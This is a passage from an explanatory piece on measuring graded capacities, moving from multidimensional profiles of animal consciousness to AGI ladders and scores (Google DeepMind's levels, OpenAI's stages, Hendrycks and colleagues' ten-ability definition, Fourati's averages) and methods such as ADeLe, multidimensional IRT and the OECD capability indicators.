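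Integration across time ranges from experiencing movement as continuous to remembering the past and imagining the future. California scrub-jays take future needs into account when they choose where to store food. Birch and colleagues regard this as promising evidence of such integration, though other researchers have criticised studies of this kind.

The last dimension is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. In a 2019 study, researchers put a coloured mark on the throats of cleaner wrasse, a small fish. Fish that could see the mark in a mirror often scraped their throats, as if to remove a parasite. Fish with a transparent mark or no mirror did this far less often. The result is controversial. Birch and colleagues interpret the test as showing awareness of one's own body, which is a more limited capacity than awareness of oneself as having experiences.

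All these experiments measure behaviour or learning, and inferring conscious experience from either is uncertain. A rat might weigh sugar against cold without feeling anything. Birch and colleagues accept this and recommend drawing conclusions from several different experiments whose results agree.

They also draw profiles for elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish), with separate entries for the richness of vision and touch. They describe these profiles as conjectures, because researchers can't yet measure all five dimensions numerically. In some cases they can tentatively rank animals on a single dimension. For example, anatomy suggests that experience is more unified in mammals than in birds, and more unified in birds than in cephalopods, although better evidence could overturn this.

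### Who chooses the dimensions?

Birch and colleagues' choice of five dimensions is pragmatic, since they say a list capturing every interesting difference would never end. Visual richness alone could be divided into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. A single figure for vision is reasonable if species that do well on one of these usually do well on the others. Otherwise, Birch and colleagues would consider replacing it with three narrower figures. Researchers use factor analysis to try to answer the same question about test scores, which is whether the measures vary together closely enough to be combined. For animals, the answer could differ from one group to another.

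These scientists treat self-awareness and integration across time as different dimensions, so an animal could in principle have one without the other. Dimensions can still be correlated. These two might well rise together, and the scientists would regard that as an interesting finding.

Other researchers have proposed quite different dimensions. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, propose quality, abstractness, complexity and usefulness. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen suggested two families of dimensions, one for the contents of consciousness and one for their uses. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* treats the choice of dimensions for global states as unsettled. One group that Páleník discusses tried to derive dimensions from brain scans by looking for the main patterns of variation. It found three, which it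 interpreted as awareness, sensory organisation and arousal. But a different kind of scan, or different conditions, might have given other patterns.

Páleník considers choosing the dimensions more fundamental than deciding how to combine them, and suggests that any widely accepted model will probably be a hierarchy like the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities.

### What carries over to AI capability

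The argument that consciousness doesn't come in degrees doesn't apply to a capability index, because skills clearly do. A model that solves 60 of 100 programming problems is better at those problems than one that solves 40 of them, and understanding this comparison doesn't require a theory of programming. Critics of a single scale for AI therefore can't dismiss "more capable" as meaningless the way Bayne, Hohwy and Owen dismissed "more conscious".

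The argument about order applies to AI models only when their profiles cross, meaning each model beats the other on at least one ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow bell curves, two benchmarks with that correlation would rank about one pair of models in four in opposite orders. Crossing becomes more common with more than two abilities. The table gives the chance that one of two randomly chosen models beats the other on every ability, under the same assumption about the curves.

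| Number of abilities in the profile | If the abilities are unrelated | If every pair correlates at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |

A single ranking is much more useful when abilities are strongly correlated. Even then, if models are compared on five abilities, in about half of all pairs each model is better than the other on at least one ability. The share is higher among models of similar overall strength.

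When two AI models each score higher than the other on some dimensions, it is often easier to justify a set of weights than it is for dimensions of consciousness. A software company can give coding more weight because it knows what work it needs done. A government checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon can give most of the weight to the relevant skills.

The perturbational complexity index suggests that a single AI number could also show whether a model is likely to have a particular ability, even if the distances on its scale meant very little. To set a cut-off, researchers would need models already known to have or lack the ability, just as Casarotto and colleagues needed people who could say whether they had been conscious. They would also need to check the cut-off on new kinds of model, since measures that agree about familiar cases can disagree about unfamiliar ones,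 as happened with ketamine.

Choosing dimensions is a problem for profiles as well as indices, because the choice affects which models look comparable. Suppose one model beats another on all five abilities in a profile. If someone adds a sixth ability on which the weaker model is better, neither model is better on every ability, even though the models haven't changed. With enough narrow abilities, almost any two models become incomparable, even a very strong one and a weak one that is unusually good at a single task. Each dimension in a profile therefore needs a justification, as each weight in an index does.

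## Ladders and scores for artificial general intelligence

AI developers have ladders too, usually with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at or near the top. Google DeepMind published one in 2023, OpenAI's was reported in 2024, and in 2025 a large group of researchers proposed a score out of 100. Each combines many abilities into a single level or score, but in a different way.

### Google DeepMind's levels

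*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well, and is rated as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
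|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
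| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The table is a small profile because it rates each system on both performance and generality. AlphaGo is three levels above the ChatGPT of 2023 on performance but below it on generality, so neither system ranks higher on both. People who say only that a model has reached "level 2" leave out its generality. Morris and colleagues also want developers to publish the mixture of levels behind a model's overall rating. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

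The percentiles refer to people who already have the skill. For example, the comparison group for English writing is adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is fairer than comparing a model with everyone, but the same level can then stand for very different abilities. The median person who can write an email is an ordinary office worker, while the median person who can read Sumerian is probably a professional scholar. Percentiles also stop being informative once a system beats everyone, so Stockfish, a chess program, could keep improving for decades without leaving level 5.

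Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but they don't specify what share counts as most. They expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly too. The choice of share can change a system's level. Suppose a system takes ten tests and scores at the 99th, 97th, 95th, 93rd, 91st, 80th, 70th, 60th, 30th and 10th percentiles of skilled adults. If a system must reach a level on half of the tests, this one is an Expert AGI. If the required share is 80%, it is a Competent AGI, and at 90% it is only an Emerging AGI.

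Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether any of them, such as learning new skills, should be required. They call for a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, but they didn't build one.

Another complaint is that generality has only two values, and a system that handles nearly all written work but can't process images doesn't fit well in either. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced the two values with five, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents. That is an improvement, but someone still has to decide what counts as a task.

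### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages as chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which take actions; innovators, which aid in invention; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization. Quartz adds that a reasoner solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and that an agent can act for its user for several days. OpenAI's executives thought at the time that the company was at the first stage and close to the second.

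These stages describe different abilities, whereas Google DeepMind's levels describe different degrees of performance. A ladder of different abilities works only if systems acquire them in a fixed order. If a system either has or hasn't reached each of five stages, there are 32 possible combinations, but only six fit the ladder: none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. Psychologists call a set of test items a Guttman scale if anyone who passes a harder item also passes all the easier ones.

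AlphaFold is one system that doesn't fit OpenAI's scale. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists can, so it aids discovery, but it can't hold a conversation. It has something close to the scale's fourth ability without the first. A defender could reasonably reply that OpenAI meant the scale only for general models descended from chatbots, but that would make it a forecast about one line of products.

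Some of the order is plausible for that line of products. Doing the work of an organization involves solving problems and taking actions, so the fifth stage seems to require the abilities of the second and third. The order of agents and innovators is much less certain. A model could suggest the key idea for a new proof in a single reply without being able to work unsupervised for days. Another could spend a week rearranging travel bookings without being able to invent anything. If models can reach these two stages in either order, nobody can tell from a "stage 4" rating whether a model has the abilities of stage 3.

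The stages also have no set thresholds, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that none of them is labeled AGI. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's charter describes AGI as AI that surpasses humans at most economically valuable work. The fifth stage seems closest to that description, but OpenAI could announce progress up the scale without saying where AGI falls on it.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the total score. Each ability covers several narrower ones with their own weights. For instance, speech recognition is worth 4 of the 10 points for hearing, and musical judgement is worth 1.

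The scores date from October 2025. GPT-6 Astra and other newer models have since overtaken GPT-5, so its 57% is a historical figure.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
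| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The first release gave GPT-5 a total of 58% because of an adding-up error in working memory, and some later work uses that figure.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead. The total rose from 27% to 57%, but the scores for long-term memory storage, retrieval and speed didn't change. Storage means learning new things from experience and keeping them, and both models scored zero on it. Both also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements). Nothing in the two profiles suggests that memory storage was improving, yet extrapolating from the totals would put a model at 100% in about three more years.

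The score also depends on the choice to weight abilities equally. If storage and retrieval were combined into one of nine equally weighted abilities, with each contributing half its points, GPT-5 would score 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable. They describe tasks that people can check by hand, not an automatic test, and they expect different graders to give somewhat different scores.

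They acknowledge that the total can hide a serious weakness. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, which means it has full marks on the nine other abilities. It would still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, so they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

### Averages and weakest links

Adding up points assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine that its weakest component holds back, which is an argument against adding. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took up this problem. Fourati uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*, where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities:

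M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the minimum, which is the score of the weakest ability. Fourati's own measure is the average of M_p over *p* from −1 to 1.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Fourati's measure | Geometric mean | Minimum |
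|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on all ten abilities | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 on five, 0 on five | 50 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 on nine, 0 on one | 90 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 (October 2025) | 57 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

The first two systems have the same arithmetic mean, although one is mediocre at everything and the other is perfect at half the abilities and useless at the rest. The geometric mean separates them completely, but it gives the second and third systems the same score. The minimum shows no progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so it is a poor way to track progress.

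Penalising zeros so heavily also makes the result depend on how exact the zeros are. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, not 0, because the calculation replaces every zero with about a millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39 and its score on Fourati's measure would rise from 24 to about 36. A short test can't show whether a model that failed every question would have got one in a hundred right or one in a million, so these differences don't reflect anything measured.

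Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean also needs a scale with a true zero. A model with scores of 40 and 40 and a model with scores of 20 and 80 both have a geometric mean of 40. If easier tests raise every score by ten points, the geometric means become 50 and about 52, and the less balanced model ranks higher.

The same advance can look much larger under one of these rules than under another. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55.

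Fourati supports the new measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since there is no particular reason for percentages on two unrelated scales to agree. The puzzle scores have also risen since then, with GPT-5.5 reaching 85% by April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2* page. On Fourati's measure, a model with a zero on any of the ten abilities can't score above 38%, so the two figures could have stayed close only if newer models had also gained long-term memory.

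How well one ability can substitute for another is partly an empirical question. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers compensate for missing memory by giving a model huge amounts of text at the start of each task, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. They call these "contortions" and think they won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Still, people found GPT-5 useful for a great deal of work even though it scored zero for memory storage. The arithmetic mean probably overstates how well strengths make up for weaknesses, while the geometric mean and the minimum clearly understate it.

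The minimum is the right rule for deciding whether a system meets the definition of AGI, because a system that lacks one of the ten abilities doesn't match a well-educated adult, however good it is at the others. Every rule gives 100% only to a system with full marks on all ten abilities. The rules differ only in how much partial credit they give, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that a system has come 57% of the way to AGI. Fourati accepts that no single number captures general intelligence and suggests showing how M_p changes with *p*.

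Some newer ladders explicitly rate a system by its weakest results. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result. To reach a level, the system has to pass a threshold in every family. Adding a test can lower a system's level but never raise it, so levels assigned before and after the addition may not be comparable.

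*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for its levels. To reach level 2, for instance, a system must keep improving itself for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain. Such thresholds are easy to check, which makes them a clear improvement on criteria like "most tasks", but it isn't obvious why seven days should matter more than five or ten.

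### Human abilities as a checklist for machines

Psychologists built the CHC model from differences between people, so it can miss an ability that nearly all people share to the same degree, even if machines lack it. A machine may also be strong in one ability and weak in another that usually accompanies it in people.

A test can also measure something different in a machine than in a person. Repeating a list of digits is hard for people because they can hold only a few items in mind, but a language model still has the list in its input. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and none with sounds or images, which would be very strange in a person. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and Morris and colleagues raise a similar concern about using human psychological tests on computers.

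Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with a framework that has its own list of ten abilities but no total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Both this list and the 2025 one are meant to describe human cognition, but they differ a good deal. Mathematics is a separate ability on the 2025 list but not on this one. Speed counts for a tenth of the 2025 score, while Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and suggest measuring it separately.

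They plan to give AI systems and people the same private tests, with the same tools, and report the percentage of people that a system beats on each ability. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would be easier to beat than the skilled adults used in the 2023 levels, so percentiles from the two schemes aren't comparable.

If scores on the ten abilities follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. A system at the median on every ability would beat half of people on each one, but only one in eleven on all ten. "Human-level" can therefore mean quite different things even when everyone agrees on the tests.

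So far, the framework's published profiles describe only hypothetical systems, and many of the abilities it lists lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and also launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes to create tests for the five abilities with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

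Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition won't be relevant to AI, and that AI systems will have abilities that aren't on the list. Systems can already perceive the world through laser ranging, which people can't. Krakauer goes further and suggests talking about dimensions of intelligence, so that humans, animals and machines can each be strong in different ones.

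A list of human abilities is the obvious checklist for testing whether a machine can do what a person can, even if it describes the inner workings of machines badly. It is a poor guide to what a machine can do beyond that. A model that knows far more than any well-educated adult still gets at most 10 points for knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues also define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. They write that such systems could arrive before or after AGI, so a system with a low AGI score could still be dangerous.

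### Why ladders are still useful

Ladders are public and easy to understand, and writing one down forces its makers to define their terms. Morris and colleagues took inspiration for Google DeepMind's ladder from the levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. Their ladder helps clarify old disagreements about AGI, because people who seemed to disagree about what the models could do were partly using the term for different levels. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models already were AGI. Their definition matches level 1 on the ladder, Emerging AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4.

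Without a shared definition, claims about AGI are hard to check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026) and welcomed people to "the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about history, not a report that Astra had passed a test for AGI.

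A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, one of the 2025 definition's co-authors, objected that Huang had given no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang lacked a definition, but criticizes Marcus for then switching from the 2025 definition to a different, more demanding list of requirements.

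A published scheme makes both moves easier to spot. Anyone could run the 2025 tasks on Astra and report its scores on all ten abilities. If it still scored zero for memory storage, it wouldn't be AGI by that definition, even with full marks on the other nine.

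## How multidimensional profiles of AI ability are built

To build a profile, researchers have to estimate each ability separately, but most test questions require several at once. A physics problem requires reading, mathematics and knowledge of physics, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them was missing. Some researchers choose the abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question requires. Others infer the dimensions from the pattern of scores. The OECD instead asked experts to place AI on a set of scales.

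### Rating what each question demands

The best-developed method of the first kind is ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* sets out its 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating a question from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy sums marked all-or-nothing are harder to get right than one, but the arithmetic is the same.

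In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look requires realising that she wrongly believes the marble is still in the basket. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers built the profiles in four steps:

1. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on all 18 rubrics. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
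2. They gave the questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.
3. For each ability, they grouped the questions by the level they demanded, leaving out any question that demanded a higher level of something else.
4. They fitted a falling S-shaped curve to each model's success rate at these levels. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

For knowledge of natural science, step 3 left 3,785 questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of them correctly, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, so its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower the model's average below 40%, but it wouldn't change the model's success rate at any level or its ability. Unlike an ECI value, the ability estimate also doesn't depend on how other models did.

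Such profiles can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GsM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its quantitative reasoning was at level 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while the hard olympiad problems require about level 4 or 5 in several abilities. Across the 15 models, a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length were better at mathematics, logic and understanding other minds.

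The ratings also show what a benchmark tests. One set of questions from civil service exams is meant to measure logical reasoning, but the questions differ more in how much applied and social science they require than in how much reasoning they require. None of the benchmarks the researchers analysed covered a good range of levels on everything it was meant to measure while keeping other demands low.

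Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900 of the ratings and agreed well with GPT-4o, but a check by people who hadn't helped write the rubrics would have been stronger. To make levels comparable between abilities, the researchers assumed that about a tenth as many people can answer questions at each successive level, so about one person in 100 should manage a level-3 question and one in 1,000 a level-4 question. They haven't tested this assumption on people. They also call the scales ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2, but for now this is true only by definition.

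The filter in step 3 doesn't separate the abilities completely either. A question that demands level 4 in both physics and mathematics counts towards both curves, so a model that knows the physics but can't do the mathematics gets a lower estimate for both. The questions also aren't hard enough to measure the strongest models well. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, answered 84% of them correctly. For some abilities, fewer than 20 level 5 questions passed the filter, and any estimate above 5 comes from extending the curve past the hardest questions. Estimates for newer models would depend even more on this extrapolation.

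### Predicting answers on new tasks

A good profile should help predict how a model will do on work it hasn't tried. To test this, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each model on that model's earlier right and wrong answers. Each predictor was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and used the 18 ratings of each question plus a number for how hard the answer is to guess.

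They compared it with two alternatives that used the question text instead of ratings: a small Llama model further trained for this purpose, and a random forest that used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a question the model being tested got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

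On tasks that the predictors hadn't seen in training, the ratings reached 0.81, only slightly above the Llama model's 0.79, while the word embeddings reached 0.74. On new benchmarks the ratings fell to 0.75, and the alternatives fell further. The probabilities were also fairly accurate, off by an average of about two percentage points on new tasks and four on new benchmarks.

The ratings have practical advantages that AUROC doesn't measure. Once the questions have ratings, training a predictor on them takes about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, while the Llama predictor took around 300 hours on a graphics processor. Someone can also rate a new question before any model has tried it, whereas item response theory needs some results first. But the random forest used the ratings and a model's past answers, not the model's 18 ability levels, so the test is direct evidence that the ratings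 are informative and only indirect evidence for the profiles.

### Inferring abilities from scores

Multidimensional IRT needs no ratings. It extends the one-dimensional formula behind the ECI by giving each test taker several abilities. A version of the ECI from September 2026 uses four:

score(m, b) = g_b + (1 − g_b) σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

Here θ_m1 to θ_m4 are the abilities of test taker *m*, and a_b1 to a_b4 are the nonnegative weights of those abilities on benchmark *b*. The weighted sum must exceed the difficulty, d_b, for a score above the midpoint, and g_b is the score expected from guessing.

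In this formula, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark weights two abilities at 1 each and has a difficulty of 4, a test taker with abilities of 4 and 0 gets the same predicted score as one with 2 and 2. A formula in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once was also tried for the four-axis index, but the calculation did not converge.

They wanted more than one dimension because they had added human scores to the table. Average people scored 77% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, while highly skilled people from other fields scored 22% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do badly on the puzzles and well on the science questions. A single ability can't produce both results, because whoever has more of it should do better on both tests. To include people in a one-number version,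 they had to drop eight benchmarks that people find easy.

### Turning the axes

A statistical model can find dimensions in test scores, but it can't determine what those dimensions represent. Suppose AI models' scores on a coding test and a mathematics test depend on two uncorrelated factors, each with a variance of 1, plus noise. The left half of the table gives the weights of the two factors.

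| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | New factor 1 | New factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.28 |

Factor 1 looks like coding ability and factor 2 like mathematical ability. The predicted correlation between the two tests is the sum of the products of their weights on each factor, 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.64.

Now turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new factors are

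new factor 1 = (factor 1 + factor 2)/√2

new factor 2 = (factor 1 − factor 2)/√2

These factors are also uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and the right half of the table gives their weights. The first now looks like general ability and the second like a leaning towards coding over mathematics. The predicted correlation is 0.85 × 0.85 − 0.28 × 0.28, which is again 0.64. The factors still explain 80% of each test's variance.

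A model that scores 2 on factor 1 and 0 on factor 2 looks like a coding specialist. On the new axes, the same model scores 1.4 on both factors, so it looks like a strong all-rounder that leans towards coding. Both descriptions predict that it will score 1.6 standard deviations above the average model in coding and 0.8 above it in mathematics. Rotating the axes by any other angle would fit the data equally well.

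The choice of axes can change whether one profile dominates another. If model P has 1 on both original factors and model Q has 1 on factor 1 and 0 on factor 2, P dominates Q. On the new axes, P has 1.4 and 0 while Q has 0.7 and 0.7, so neither dominates the other, although P still has the higher predicted score on both tests.

Requiring positive weights, as the four-axis index does, rules out the new axes in this example but still allows more than one angle. Turning the original axes by about 27 degrees makes coding depend only on the first factor, with a weight of 0.89, and gives mathematics weights of 0.72 and 0.54 on the two factors. The correlation is still 0.64, but the first factor now looks like something both tests need, and the second like pure mathematics. Researchers need information from outside the scores to pick one set of axes.

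### Four axes and nine groups of people

The four-axis index includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts in a field. Its makers named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it and least on the other three.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI and similar puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
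| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry, biology and physics questions, and FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks, such as freelance projects and software work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, though no leading recent model took the tests that define the axis |

The result for science mostly reflects how much the models know. On a chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%, but a chemist doesn't need to remember the whole field to do good research. Some of the human comparison groups are also very small. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, the "skilled generalist" was a single doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics, and the "domain expert" was a single person who had won three olympiad gold medals.

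Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark, and the average test taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, some runs of the calculation produced one set of axes and the rest produced another.

So they added two prior assumptions, which the calculation combines with the scores. The first is a strict order among some of the human groups. For instance, experts in a field must be at least as good as skilled generalists on all four axes, and a committee at least as good as its members. This helps to choose the axes because, as with P and Q, whether one group is ahead on every axis depends on where the axes are. The second assumption mildly favors results in which each new release in a family of models is better than the last, with a bigger expected gain after a longer gap. All the runs agreed on the axes only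 when both assumptions were used.

Both assumptions are plausible, but they affect the results. None of the experts took the puzzles that define Fluid Intelligence, while generalists took some, so the experts' lead there comes largely from the rule that they can't be worse than generalists. The assumption that AI improves matters most for new models with few scores. It weakens the index as evidence that AI is improving, because some of the improvement is built in. It still seems useful, since it made the index better at predicting hidden scores, whereas the human ordering alone made no difference.

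Even with both assumptions, six of the ten final runs placed the best models above the average person on Fluid Intelligence, while the other four placed them below. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well.

### Levels set by expert judgement

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover abilities with few good tests, including social interaction and creativity. Each of the nine indicators has five levels, from problems solved long ago (level 1) to the full range of the corresponding human ability (level 5). According to the OECD, more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. They used test results where these existed, and the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that they relied on expert judgement where there were none.

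OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024. It puts language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3. It puts social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence at level 2. These ratings predate most reasoning models and agents, so they are now out of date. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026.

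The ratings also combine the best results from different systems. Creativity is at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, while the language models of the time were typically at level 2. A robotic arm sets the level for manipulation. A reader could easily mistake the combined ratings for the profile of one versatile AI.

Equal levels on different scales also do not mean equal progress. The experts placed solving hallucination at level 5 on the knowledge scale, while the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge critically appears at level 3 on the scale for metacognition and critical thinking. The OECD acknowledges the mismatch and says future versions may need to harmonise the scales. It also attributes the narrow spread of the ratings to how the experts built the scales, with steps AI had already achieved at the bottom and those it had not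 at the top.

Expert ratings are still quick to understand, and they can cover robots and language models in one framework, which neither ADeLe nor the four-axis index does. The ADeLe Team considers its method more robust because it uses models' actual results, but accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and can complement ADeLe, especially for policymakers.

### What a profile costs

A profile needs much more data than an index. ADeLe uses thousands of answers from each model, while Ho and colleagues needed only four benchmark scores to place a model on the ECI. A smaller set of ADeLe's questions, which left out those with nearly the same demands as others, gave consistent results, so a profile can be built from fewer answers. But someone still has to run the model on the selected questions, which outsiders can't do if a developer has published only its benchmark totals.

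People also disagree about which abilities to include. ADeLe has no scales for working memory or speed, because its makers think such concepts reveal little about machines, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave those two abilities a fifth of their AGI score. The OECD drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the published set. It is unclear how much the choice of abilities affects prediction. The ADeLe Team writes that "the initial choice is not that relevant" as long as researchers then check which dimensions predict results. That is hard to reconcile with the ADeLe paper, which reports that smaller sets of rubrics and two rival lists predicted results much less well than the full set.

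A longer list of abilities also leaves fewer pairs of models that can be ranked. ADeLe compares a model with a task instead of with another model. Suppose a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of four abilities. A model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail because its second ability is too low, even though its total of 9 is higher than the total of 8 for a model with levels 1, 5, 2 and 0, which will probably succeed.

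People who want a ranking may add the dimensions back together, as the OECD did in a 2026 working paper. It compared its AI ratings with what different occupations require on the nine scales and combined the differences into an AI Capability Gap index (OECD, 2026). A smaller gap means an occupation is more exposed to AI. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative jobs had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

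It is odd that food preparation and serving ranks so high, since the work depends on hands and the OECD rates AI's manipulation of objects at only level 2. These jobs may rank high because they demand little on most of the other scales. If the gaps on each scale are simply added, a job that is one level out of AI's reach on three scales gets the same total as a job that is three levels out of reach on one. Yet AI might soon do much of the first job and be unable to do the second at all. The OECD describes exposure as multidimensional, with some occupations more exposed to language systems and others to robots, and that description is more useful than the total.

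The OECD also suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, so an AI system's weakest ability would determine whether it meets the benchmark.

### How many dimensions the data can support

For AI models alone, the factor studies described earlier support one strong dimension and probably one or two weaker ones.

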